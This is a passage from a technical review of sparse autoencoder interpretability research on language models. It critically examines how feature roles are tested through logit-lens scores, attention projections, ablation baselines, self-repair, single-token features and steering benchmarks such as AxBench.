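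Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top logit-lens tokens are all forms of "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school" rather than "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to carry the information that the current word is "primary", which later layers use to predict the next word.

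Arad and colleagues measured this difference in 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. Its output score depends on how likely one of those 20 tokens becomes when the researchers amplify the feature after the words "In my experience,". The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A layer-22 feature whose top tokens were forms of "hair" scored 0 and 0.81. (Arad and colleagues use the output score to choose features for steering.)

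Typical input scores were high in the first half of both models, and output scores were high in the last third. Both were low in between. Most features on the left side of Gemma's U-shape therefore probably recognise tokens, even when the calculation uses their decoder directions.

An input-side reading is easy to check, since one can give the model the token and see whether the feature fires. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, built this check into WeightLens, a method for describing transcoder features:

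1. It finds the tokens whose embeddings line up unusually well with the feature's encoder direction.
2. It finds features in earlier layers whose decoder directions line up unusually well with that encoder direction, and adds the tokens that describe them.
3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the Gemma and Llama models, the rate dropped in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. For example, no single token reliably activates a feature that fires on "this" only when the word refers back to something already mentioned. Descriptions based on the activating text also scored poorly for the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

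### Checking the output predictions

To test the output side, Liu and Deng removed features that had passed and measured how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. For each one they also removed a control feature from the same layer, which had failed all three measurements, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction within 5% of the same length. They did this in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B, five of which appear here:

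| Model and layer | Median change, flagged feature | Median change, control | Pairs where the flagged feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the flagged features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

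This is good evidence that the flagged features affect the model, but the comparison favours them in two ways. Liu and Deng measured both effects on the flagged feature's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the control to influence. They also tested each flagged feature on the prompt that activated it most strongly, while the control only had to be active there. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder direction multiplied by its activation, so matching the length of the directions does not ensure that the same amount is removed.

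Liu and Deng also took a second measurement that does not depend on the choice of token. They compared the model's whole output distribution before and after each removal using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The median divergences were 0.02 to 0.38 for flagged features and at most 0.005 for controls. The difference in activation could still explain some of this gap.

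The reported logit changes are also absolute values, so they don't distinguish a lower logit, which should result from removing a feature that promotes the token, from a higher one. This matters most in Gemma's early layers, where the top token may be the one the feature recognises. Every test also used the prompt that activated the feature most strongly, so the tests didn't measure what the feature does at ordinary strength. This calls for caution because the Arabic-script feature was far less specific when weakly active.

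### Query specialists and key hubs

Many features promote no recognisable group of tokens. Some of them may instead help the model decide where to attend, which the query and key projections can detect. For features i and j, the attention score in one head is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m

where m is the number of coordinates in the query. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already derived a similar coefficient for pairs of features.

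As a toy example, suppose a head processing "The keys on the table" has two-dimensional queries and keys. A feature active at "table" gives that position the query (3, 1). Other features give "keys" the key (2, 0) and "table" the key (0, 1). The scores are 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 for "keys" and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for "table". If the head can attend only to these two positions, the softmax gives 97% of the attention to "keys". Without the query feature, both scores are zero and the attention splits evenly.

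Liu and Deng simulated this competition with every feature in the dictionary as a possible key. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, the ten keys it attends to most receive more than 95% of its attention. A key hub is a feature that, in at least one head, receives on average more than 25% of the attention from each of the ten queries that attend to it most.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
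|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

If more than half the features in a model are query specialists, the term is not very selective. The simulation may also exaggerate how focused they are. Normalising each decoder direction separately makes it as long as a full residual vector, which increases the scores and sharpens the softmax. Liu and Deng found that features ranked in nearly the same order with and without normalisation, but whether a feature passes the 95% threshold depends on the size of its scores as well as their order.

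They suggest that Llama has fewer specialists partly because its dictionary is twice as large. Each feature competes with more features in the simulation, and the dictionary may split one role between several features with weaker scores. But their derivation of the splitting effect leaves out normalisation. If the split features were just shorter copies of the same direction, normalisation would restore their length and their scores.

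In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers. Gemma 2 alternates between attention over a local window and attention over the full context. Llama-3.1-8B does not alternate this way, and it showed no such pattern in its specialists. Liu and Deng conclude that the features' computational properties follow the model's architecture. But the calculation multiplies every feature by the attention weights, so the pattern might come from those weights alone. Repeating the calculation with random directions in place of the features would help to settle this.

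In most Gemma layers and in Llama's later layers, features that fail the token test tend to have stronger attention scores than those that pass. The reverse can be true in Llama's early layers. The two groups' scores overlap a lot, so failing the token test is weak evidence that a feature specialises in attention.

Removing the specialists changed attention. Liu and Deng measured the KL divergence between a head's attention before and after the removal. In the toy example, this would be about 0.56. For query specialists, the median was between 0.01 and 0.25, depending on the model and layer, and the median ratio to a matched control was between 43 and 2,161. For key hubs, they measured the change in the average attention from later positions, and the median ratio was between 9 and 37. The median absolute change for key hubs was small, at most about 0.3 percentage points, partly because the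 average covers dozens of positions.

These tests again used each feature's strongest prompt and controls not matched for activation. Liu and Deng also measured the control's effect in the head they had chosen for the flagged feature. The results support the prediction that flagged features influence that head, but don't show that any of the model's behaviour depends on the change in attention.

The projections also cover only the next attention layer, so a feature with low scores may still have a role in an MLP layer or a later attention head.

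High scores can also mislead. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so two unrelated features can have a large attention score between them. If they never occur in the same text, the score has no effect, but nothing in the weights distinguishes it from a useful one. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such interference as a central problem in moving from explaining single examples to describing a model in general.

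Researchers can avoid much of this problem by combining the weights with the features that are active on a particular prompt. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this for an attention head that helps a model choose between two names when one has already appeared twice. A few feature pairs explained the attention scores along the path studied. The query-side features recorded whether the repeated name came before or after "and", and these same features had already mattered in ablation experiments.

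## What happens when a single feature is removed?

Researchers can guess from the weights what a feature might do, then test whether anything depends on it by removing it from a running model. To ablate a feature, the researcher runs the model on a text up to the dictionary's layer, encodes the activation to measure how active the feature is, and subtracts the feature's decoder direction scaled by that amount. The remaining layers then run on the modified activation. The effect of the ablation is the difference between this output and the output with the feature still in place.

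### Choosing the baseline

Researchers measure the effect of removing a feature by comparing a run without it to a run with it still in place. A dictionary never rebuilds an activation exactly, so the original activation is x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e is the reconstruction error. Researchers can start both runs from x, which includes the error, or from x̂, which doesn't.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) encodes the activation, sets the chosen features to zero, decodes the result and adds the original reconstruction error back, which amounts to subtracting the features directly. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) searches for features that detect ungrammatical sentences, and compares reconstructions instead. It compares a run with the features unchanged to one with the candidate features set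 to zero and one with the same number of random features set to zero. The candidates pass the test only if removing them makes ungrammatical sentences more likely and barely changes the likelihood of grammatical ones.

Researchers can measure the effect of removing a feature by comparing the original activation with and without it, or the reconstruction with and without it. Comparing the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks the feature is a mistake, because the result also includes the effect of losing the reconstruction error. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on image models, warns against this and adds only the feature's own change to the original activation.

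The toy dictionary from earlier shows how reconstruction error can change a logit. Features 1 and 3 produced the reconstruction (2.2, 1.6), with feature 2 inactive. Suppose the true activation is (2.4, 1.3), so the error is (0.2, −0.3). With the same output vector (0.5, 1), the logit is 2.5 for the true activation and 2.7 for the reconstruction.

| Comparison | Removing feature 3 | "Removing" inactive feature 2 |
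|---|---|---|
| Original, error kept | 2.5 → 0.3, a fall of 2.2 | 2.5 → 2.5, no change |
| Two reconstructions | 2.7 → 0.5, a fall of 2.2 | 2.7 → 2.7, no change |
| Mixed | 2.5 → 0.5, a fall of 2.0 | 2.5 → 2.7, a rise of 0.2 |

In the mixed comparison, a feature that was never active appears to suppress the token. The two valid comparisons agree here only because the toy logit is linear. In a real model they can differ, and the one that keeps the error is closer to the model's normal operation.

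With a sound baseline, ablation results can disagree with a ranking based on association. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 features whose activity was associated with the model's answers on such tasks. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although it changed the activation four times as much as removing the 23rd did. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403.

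Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. They also tested, across four pairs of model and dictionary, how well two methods predict whether removing a feature will raise or lower the answer's score. Among removals that had any effect, a linear probe fitted to the association between activity and output predicted the right sign in 17% to 35% of cases. The model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation, predicted it in 91% to 97%. The probe probably does worse than a coin flip because it uses only the final token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

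### When nothing changes

Removing a single feature sometimes hardly changes the output. The feature may do nothing. For example, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a feature can have the right decoder direction while its encoder never responds to the concept. But removing a feature that matters can also have little effect.

One reason removing a feature can have no effect is that the dictionary may split a direction, such as colour, among several features that each fire in a different context. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls this "sharding". These features don't replace one another on the same token, but removing one will change nothing if the test texts only contain contexts where the others fire. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the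 other did too, so removing either would leave some of the shared direction behind.

Later layers can also compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the known cases, including "backup" attention heads that take over when the main ones are missing. It argues that much apparent repair comes from mechanisms that were already active before the removal. In GPT-2 small, for example, one head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Removing a component that promotes the token leaves this head with less to suppress, so its suppression weakens and partly offsets the loss.

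Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 for every unit the component adds. The net contribution is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Removing the component therefore lowers the score by 1.8 rather than 3, even though the later neuron does not repair any damage. If the neuron subtracted a full unit for every unit added, removing the component would not change the score.

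Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal gradually to distinguish counterweights, which should respond in proportion to the change, from backups, which should do nothing until the signal is weak enough. They had four chat models judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict, and moved those neurons' activations in steps towards their values on the opposite kind of statement. Of 81 later directions tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, 52 as counterweights and 16 in support of the main neurons. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The researchers tested neurons and other directions taken from the weights, chosen because they promote words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for dictionary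 features.

Which explanation is right matters little in practice to someone ablating a feature. A null result shows that the output did not depend on the feature, on these texts, with the rest of the model intact. That is evidence against the third part of a role, dependence of behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the second part, since the feature may have had large effects on the next few layers before later parts of the model offset them. One remedy is to remove more of the model, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which removes the main components first and then looks for others that have become important in their absence.

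### Features for a single word

The expected effect of an ablation is easiest to state when the feature stands for one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features among 3.9 million, from six models and three families of dictionaries. Each family is a set of dictionaries trained with the same recipe. The three are GemmaScope (grouped with a similar set for GPT-2 small), LlamaScope, and a community set that uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK.

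A feature counted as single-token if it met three conditions on its 20 most strongly activating tokens:

- The strongest activation, v₁, stands well above the next, v₂, so that (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ is at least 0.3.
- At least 60% of the 20 are the same word, ignoring capitals and (in one version) endings.
- The token is a complete word rather than a fragment.

One feature in GPT-2 small fired on "Manhattan", with a gap of 0.48 and a purity of 87%. In that model 364 features passed, 331 of them in the first layer.

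Cho and colleagues used a different test to choose features for the ablations, because almost no LlamaScope features met these conditions. They compared each feature's decoder direction with every token's embedding. A feature qualified if its cosine with the closest token was above 0.2 and the gap between its two highest cosines was larger than for 99% of the features in that layer. They then ran each model on 4,096 passages, subtracted the feature wherever it was active (keeping the reconstruction error), and recorded the average change in the logit of the feature's closest token. As controls, they used other features from the same dictionary that were about as strong when active.

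Removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, counting a layer once for each dictionary family tested on it.

| Model and dictionary family | Layers with a significant fall | Median logit change | Token keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
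| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

The decreases are consistent but mostly tiny. A change of −0.002 multiplies a token's odds by 0.998. The mean decreases are larger because a minority of features have large effects.

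The selection method also makes some fall in the logit likely. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for embedding and output, so subtracting a direction that points towards a token's embedding directly lowers that token's logit. Cho and colleagues checked for this with controls whose decoder directions were as close to the embedding as possible. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases, though close matches were scarce. In layer 1 of Llama, where no control was nearly as aligned with the embedding, the mean fall was 1.91 for single-token features and 1.32 for the controls.

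I put less weight on the main comparison with controls because the researchers measured the controls at the positions where the single-token feature fired, and a control may well be inactive there. In two of the seven configurations, the median change for controls rounded to zero at five decimal places. If many controls were inactive, a significant result means little more than that removing the feature lowers the logit by some amount.

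The choice of logit also affects what the result shows. Logits score candidates for the next token. If a feature fires on "Manhattan" and the experiment measures the logit for "Manhattan", it measures how strongly the model predicts a second "Manhattan" right after the first, though the word rarely appears twice in a row. A fall in that score shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the feature is necessary for processing or using the word.

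The effects varied by type of word:

| Type of word | Features | Mean logit change | Changed by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 176 | −0.52 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.22 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.07 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.06 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.03 | 9% |

A change of −0.52 cuts a token's odds by about 40%, and a change of −0.06 cuts them by about 6%. The gap may exist because numbers and function words often recur within a few tokens, so lowering their logits would more often hurt the model's predictions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

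The effect of removing a feature also depended on its layer. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the mean fall grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last. Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how much each removal disrupted the layers after it, and found that early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as late ones. They conclude that early features support later computation while late features shape the output directly.

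The first half of that conclusion is less certain. If the total is a plain sum over later layers, early removals will tend to have larger totals because more layers are counted. A layer in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has roughly eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. The output effect also does not grow with depth in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean fall was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and was only 0.11 in layer 30.

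### The same word in another dictionary

Under LlamaScope, 96% to 98% of tokens recovered after Cho and colleagues removed a feature, which is the most awkward result (last column of the first table). They used the logit lens to rank every token at the layer where they removed the feature, and counted a token as recovered if its new rank was no worse than twice its old rank, with some allowance for tokens near the top. Removing a feature significantly disturbed at least one later layer for 92% to 100% of starting layers under GemmaScope and BatchTopK, compared with 31% to 34% under LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues describe LlamaScope features as locally redundant.

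"Recovered" is a misleading word for this, because no later layer has yet run that could compensate for the removal. The token's rank just never moved far, though a token ranked 10,000th could drop to 20,000th and still count as recovered. Llama-3.1-8B has both the highest recovery rate in the table and by far the largest median fall in the final logit, so a feature can look redundant when measured by rank but still affect the logit.

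The experiments used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and GemmaScope and BatchTopK only on Gemma models, although the abstract describes the contrast as one between dictionary families "on the same base model". The models also differ in whether they reuse their embeddings as output vectors, which affects what the logit lens shows in early layers. So the LlamaScope result cannot show that the training recipe alone makes a feature necessary or redundant.

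The evidence from Gemma alone is more modest, but it supports the same conclusion. On Gemma-3-1B, 91% of tokens kept their rank with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both families had a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing it lowered the logit by 0.38 under GemmaScope and 2.72 under BatchTopK. Removing a feature disturbed roughly the same number of later layers in both families in 93% of cases for terms from code and mathematics, but in only 29% of cases for function words.

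The effect of removing a feature can also depend on how many features the dictionary allows to be active at once. Cho and colleagues compared four TopK dictionaries that differed in this number but had the same width and were on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The mean fall was 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100, probably because each feature contributes less when more of them are used to rebuild an activation.

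All these Gemma comparisons use the same model weights, so the differences must come from the dictionaries. An ablation measures the effect of removing one dictionary's portion of "al", and how much of the word that portion covers depends on the dictionary's training. The claim that the model itself has a part for "al" requires, at a minimum, that other reasonable dictionaries contain a feature whose removal has much the same effect.

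*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) applied this standard to image models, changing only the random seed used in training. A feature passed if removing its closest match from another run reproduced the original effect to within half of that effect's size. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, compared with none when Li shuffled the matches. Some ablation effects evidently reflect more than how one run divided the activation, but a successful ablation in a single run doesn't show whether its effect is one of them.

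### Capturing a phenomenon and controlling it

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) scored detection and influence separately for linguistic phenomena broader than a single word. They covered 145 phenomena in English and Chinese, such as the passive voice, metaphor and politeness. For each, they wrote 50 sentences containing the phenomenon and 50 minimally edited versions without it, for instance replacing "is eaten" with "eats".

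The capturing score combines two probabilities estimated from these pairs. Sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an inactive feature switches on when the phenomenon is added. Necessity (PN) is the chance that an active feature switches off when the phenomenon is removed. The score is their harmonic mean, 2·PS·PN/(PS + PN), which is high only if both are high. Despite their causal names, both probabilities describe only how the feature responds to changes in the text.

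To measure the controlling score, Jing and colleagues set features in Llama-3.1-8B to zero or to a high value, then asked GPT-4o whether the phenomenon had become less or more prominent in the model's writing. Both runs used the reconstruction, so the baseline was sound. They repeated each test 50 times and ran the same tests on random features from the same layer.

| Phenomenon | Less prominent after removal | Random removal | More prominent after amplification | Random amplification |
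|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 48% | 44% | 12% | 4% |
| Linking verbs | 48% | 40% | 52% | 24% |
| Causality | 40% | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| Simile | 48% | 52% | 72% | 52% |
| Politeness | 44% | 20% | 60% | 32% |

The controlling score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for removal and amplification, each adjusted for the random rate. For politeness, the adjusted rates are (44 − 20)/44 = 0.55 for removal and (60 − 32)/(100 − 32) = 0.41 for amplification, which gives a score of 0.47. The score for the past tense is only 0.08.

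Capturing scores were consistently high. In the layers reported, the English averages ranged from 0.75 for word structure to 0.82 for syntax. But removing the feature had a clearly larger effect than the random control only for politeness. With 50 trials, a gap of four percentage points is a difference of two trials, and for similes, removing random features had a larger effect. Jing and colleagues write that all the features they tested had clear causal effects, but the removal results don't support this.

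They suggest that other features compensate for the missing one. That is plausible, but their own follow-up gives it little help. For similes and politeness, they removed up to four related features from the same layer at once, and the advantage over random removals hardly grew. Any compensation would have to come from further features or from other layers. (Joint removal does work elsewhere, for example on features that help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*.)

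### Features that predict wrong answers

A feature could also predict that a model is about to make a mistake without contributing to it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using two Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets. Classifiers that used the features at the end of the prompt predicted mistakes moderately well. Given a wrong answer and a correct one, they rated the wrong answer as more likely to be wrong about 72% of the time.

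Many of the predictive features tracked the format of the question, the letter of the correct option or the topic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues filtered these out as far as they could, then kept the 55 features whose decoder directions pointed strongly towards the logit of the correct letter or its closest rival. They chose another 22 from the text of the correct option or the strongest wrong one, which requires knowing the answer in advance.

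Each test edited one feature at a time on up to ten prompts, keeping the reconstruction error. The five edits on each prompt were setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by three different amounts. Each test measured the change in the margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. The results below combine all five edits, so they aren't a pure test of removal.

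| Where the edit applied | Features | Average size of margin change | Feature–prompt pairs | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 0.158 | 4,222 | 6 | 6 |
| Question | Random | 0.135 | 3,030 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer options | Selected | 0.216 | 4,034 | 8 | 10 |
| Answer options | Random | 0.159 | 2,679 | 7 | 2 |
| End of prompt | Selected | 0.154 | 500 | 1 | 3 |
| End of prompt | Random | 0.237 | 1,990 | 10 | 9 |

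The selected features moved the margin somewhat more than random features did in the question and the options, but less at the end of the prompt. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the edits, a clear difference remained only in the options.

Editing a single feature almost never changed the model's answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report how many answers changed, not how many features changed an answer, but there were only 15 corrections in total, so at most 15 of the 55 features can have corrected anything. They report that editing selected features in the question and options corrected 0.189% of initially wrong cases, compared with 0.058% for random features. This comparison counts each of the five edits separately. The rates are 0.17% and 0.14% when each pair of feature and prompt is counted once and prompts the model had answered correctly are included.

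Counting changed answers can miss small effects, though. The smaller model gave a wrong answer with at least 70% confidence on 52% of the test prompts. At that confidence, the correct letter's logit is at least 0.85 below the wrong letter's, a gap several times the average change from an edit. A feature could therefore contribute to the error even if editing it alone didn't correct the answer. Changes in the margin between the logits are better evidence, and they show a small effect whose direction was not consistent when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

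## What happens when a feature is turned up?

Turning a feature up, or steering, tests whether the feature's direction is enough to produce an effect, even on text where the feature is normally inactive. The results are often easier to see than those of ablation, because the model starts writing about something it would not otherwise have mentioned.

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation:

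x′ = x + α m dᵢ

Here m is a scale, usually the highest activation the feature reaches on a large body of text, and α is the steering factor. The alternative is clamping, which sets the feature's activation to a fixed value v whatever it was before. If the experimenter keeps the reconstruction error, clamping amounts to

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Clamping the feature to v = 0 ablates it. If the feature is inactive, clamping it to v = αm is the same as adding αm dᵢ. Experimenters usually make the edit at every token position.

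### Choosing the strength

The model doesn't determine how large α should be, so researchers try several values and keep the one that works best. For *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 factors for each concept, chose the best using five instructions, and measured the result on five others. A score obtained this way describes a feature at its most effective tested strength, which may be far above any it reaches without steering.

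Turning one feature up strongly can weaken the rest of the activation, as the toy dictionary shows. Features 1 and 3 gave the activation (2.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2.72. Clamping the inactive feature 2 to 10 changes this to (2.2, 11.6). If normalisation then shrinks the vector back to a length of 2.72, the next layer receives about (0.51, 2.67). The first coordinate has shrunk by more than three quarters, even though the clamp changed only the second.

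Turning a feature up strongly can also put the model into states that ordinary text never produces, where past observations don't show how it will behave. Suppose the second coordinate of an activation, x₂, is always zero on ordinary text, and the output always equals the first coordinate, x₁. The model might be computing x₁ or x₁ + 5x₂. Both fit every observation, but raising x₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged in the first case and raises it by 5 in the second. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any statistic computed from activations and outputs alone.

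They also found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the activations they had observed. Almost any direction would lie mostly outside that span, because each group had at most 11 prompts, whose differences span at most 10 dimensions in a space of thousands. Their comparison with actual steering is more informative. For the features with the largest linear-probe coefficients, the coefficient typically overstated the effect of a small steering step by a factor of more than a hundred.

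### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known steering example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, and the model described itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

The experiments on code are more informative because the predicted effects were more specific. One feature fired on many kinds of programming error. Clamping it to three times its maximum on correct code made the model output a made-up error message. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code made the model output the result the code would have given without the bug. (A ReLU feature's activation is never negative unless it is clamped.) Another feature fired on functions that add numbers. With this feature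 clamped to five times its maximum, the model was given a function that multiplies its two inputs. It output 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, and described the function as returning their sum.

In each case, the researchers had labeled the feature using only the text that activated it, and the label matched the effect of turning the feature up in other contexts. So later layers respond to these directions in a way that fits the labels.

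The Golden Gate experiment does not show that the model relies on the feature when it discusses the bridge normally. Templeton and colleagues chose their introductory features because they had straightforward interpretations, and did not rigorously compare feature steering with other steering methods. They call the results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features, but they acknowledge a significant limitation, which is that they lack a rigorous test of whether features capture the model's computation. The evidence for the addition feature is stronger because, without steering, it was among the ten features with the strongest estimated influence on the output when the model worked through code containing an addition function.

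### Input features and output features

Many features do not behave like the Golden Gate feature. The difference shows in the input and output scores that Arad and colleagues defined, both of which start from L, the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the input score, take up to 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly, and let T be the set of tokens where it peaks. Then

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

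For the output score, they run the model with and without strong amplification of the feature. In each run they find the highest-ranked token from L and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so even a token ranked 100th keeps more than 99.9% of its probability in this formula. The rank therefore hardly matters.

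The "hair" feature described earlier has a high output score. Turning it up to a well-chosen strength led the model to continue "She saw" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model just repeated "hair". The "primary" feature, which has a high input score but not a high output score, had no visible effect at moderate strengths.

Arad and colleagues found that most features had a high value on one of the two scores and almost zero on the other. The few that were high on both often promoted a word that tends to follow the one they detect. A feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "long" made it write "term". "Lenses" and "term" were also among the features' top 20 tokens, so they counted towards the output score. A feature can therefore have a high output score without promoting the concept in its label.

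To test whether the output score identifies good features for steering, the researchers generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how often tokens from L appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9. Choosing the same number of features at random made no significant difference, and selecting by output score still helped among late-layer features alone. But the test is close to circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

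### AxBench

AxBench provides a more independent test. Wu and colleagues studied two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, taking 500 concepts for each layer from automatically written feature labels. They steered the models towards each concept while the models answered ordinary instructions. A judge model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, addressed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

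| Method | What it does | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains a small change to the weights | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
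| Difference in means | Adds the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | Adds the decoder direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, reselected | Does the same with the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

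SAE features did better than the linear probe and three other ways of finding a direction, but much worse than prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting has an advantage because these models were trained to follow instructions. The difference in means, which simply subtracts one average from another, also steered better than SAE features on average. That result doesn't show that the subtraction found one of the model's working parts, so successful steering with an SAE feature is equally weak evidence that the feature is one.

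Choosing features from labelled examples improved detection of concepts but not steering. Wu and colleagues measured detection by how often each method gives a passage containing the concept a higher score than one without it. The reselected features raised this rate from 0.695 to 0.917.

The benchmark tests a feature together with its label, so a feature with a clear effect can fail because its label describes something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single tokens rather than broader concepts, and that the low SAE scores are partly due to the limits of automatic labelling.

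### Were the features badly chosen?

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had used features that were never likely to steer. They repeated the test on the larger model and dropped features whose output score fell below a threshold:

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeat, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeat, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
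| Repeat, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the original AxBench scores, and much of it was present before they selected anything. In their own repeat, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the gain may come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge model.

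Selecting features also makes the task easier, because dropping a feature removes its concept from the average, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all the concepts. A fair comparison would rescore prompting and LoRA on only the remaining concepts. Even without this correction, the selected features scored only about half as high as prompting.

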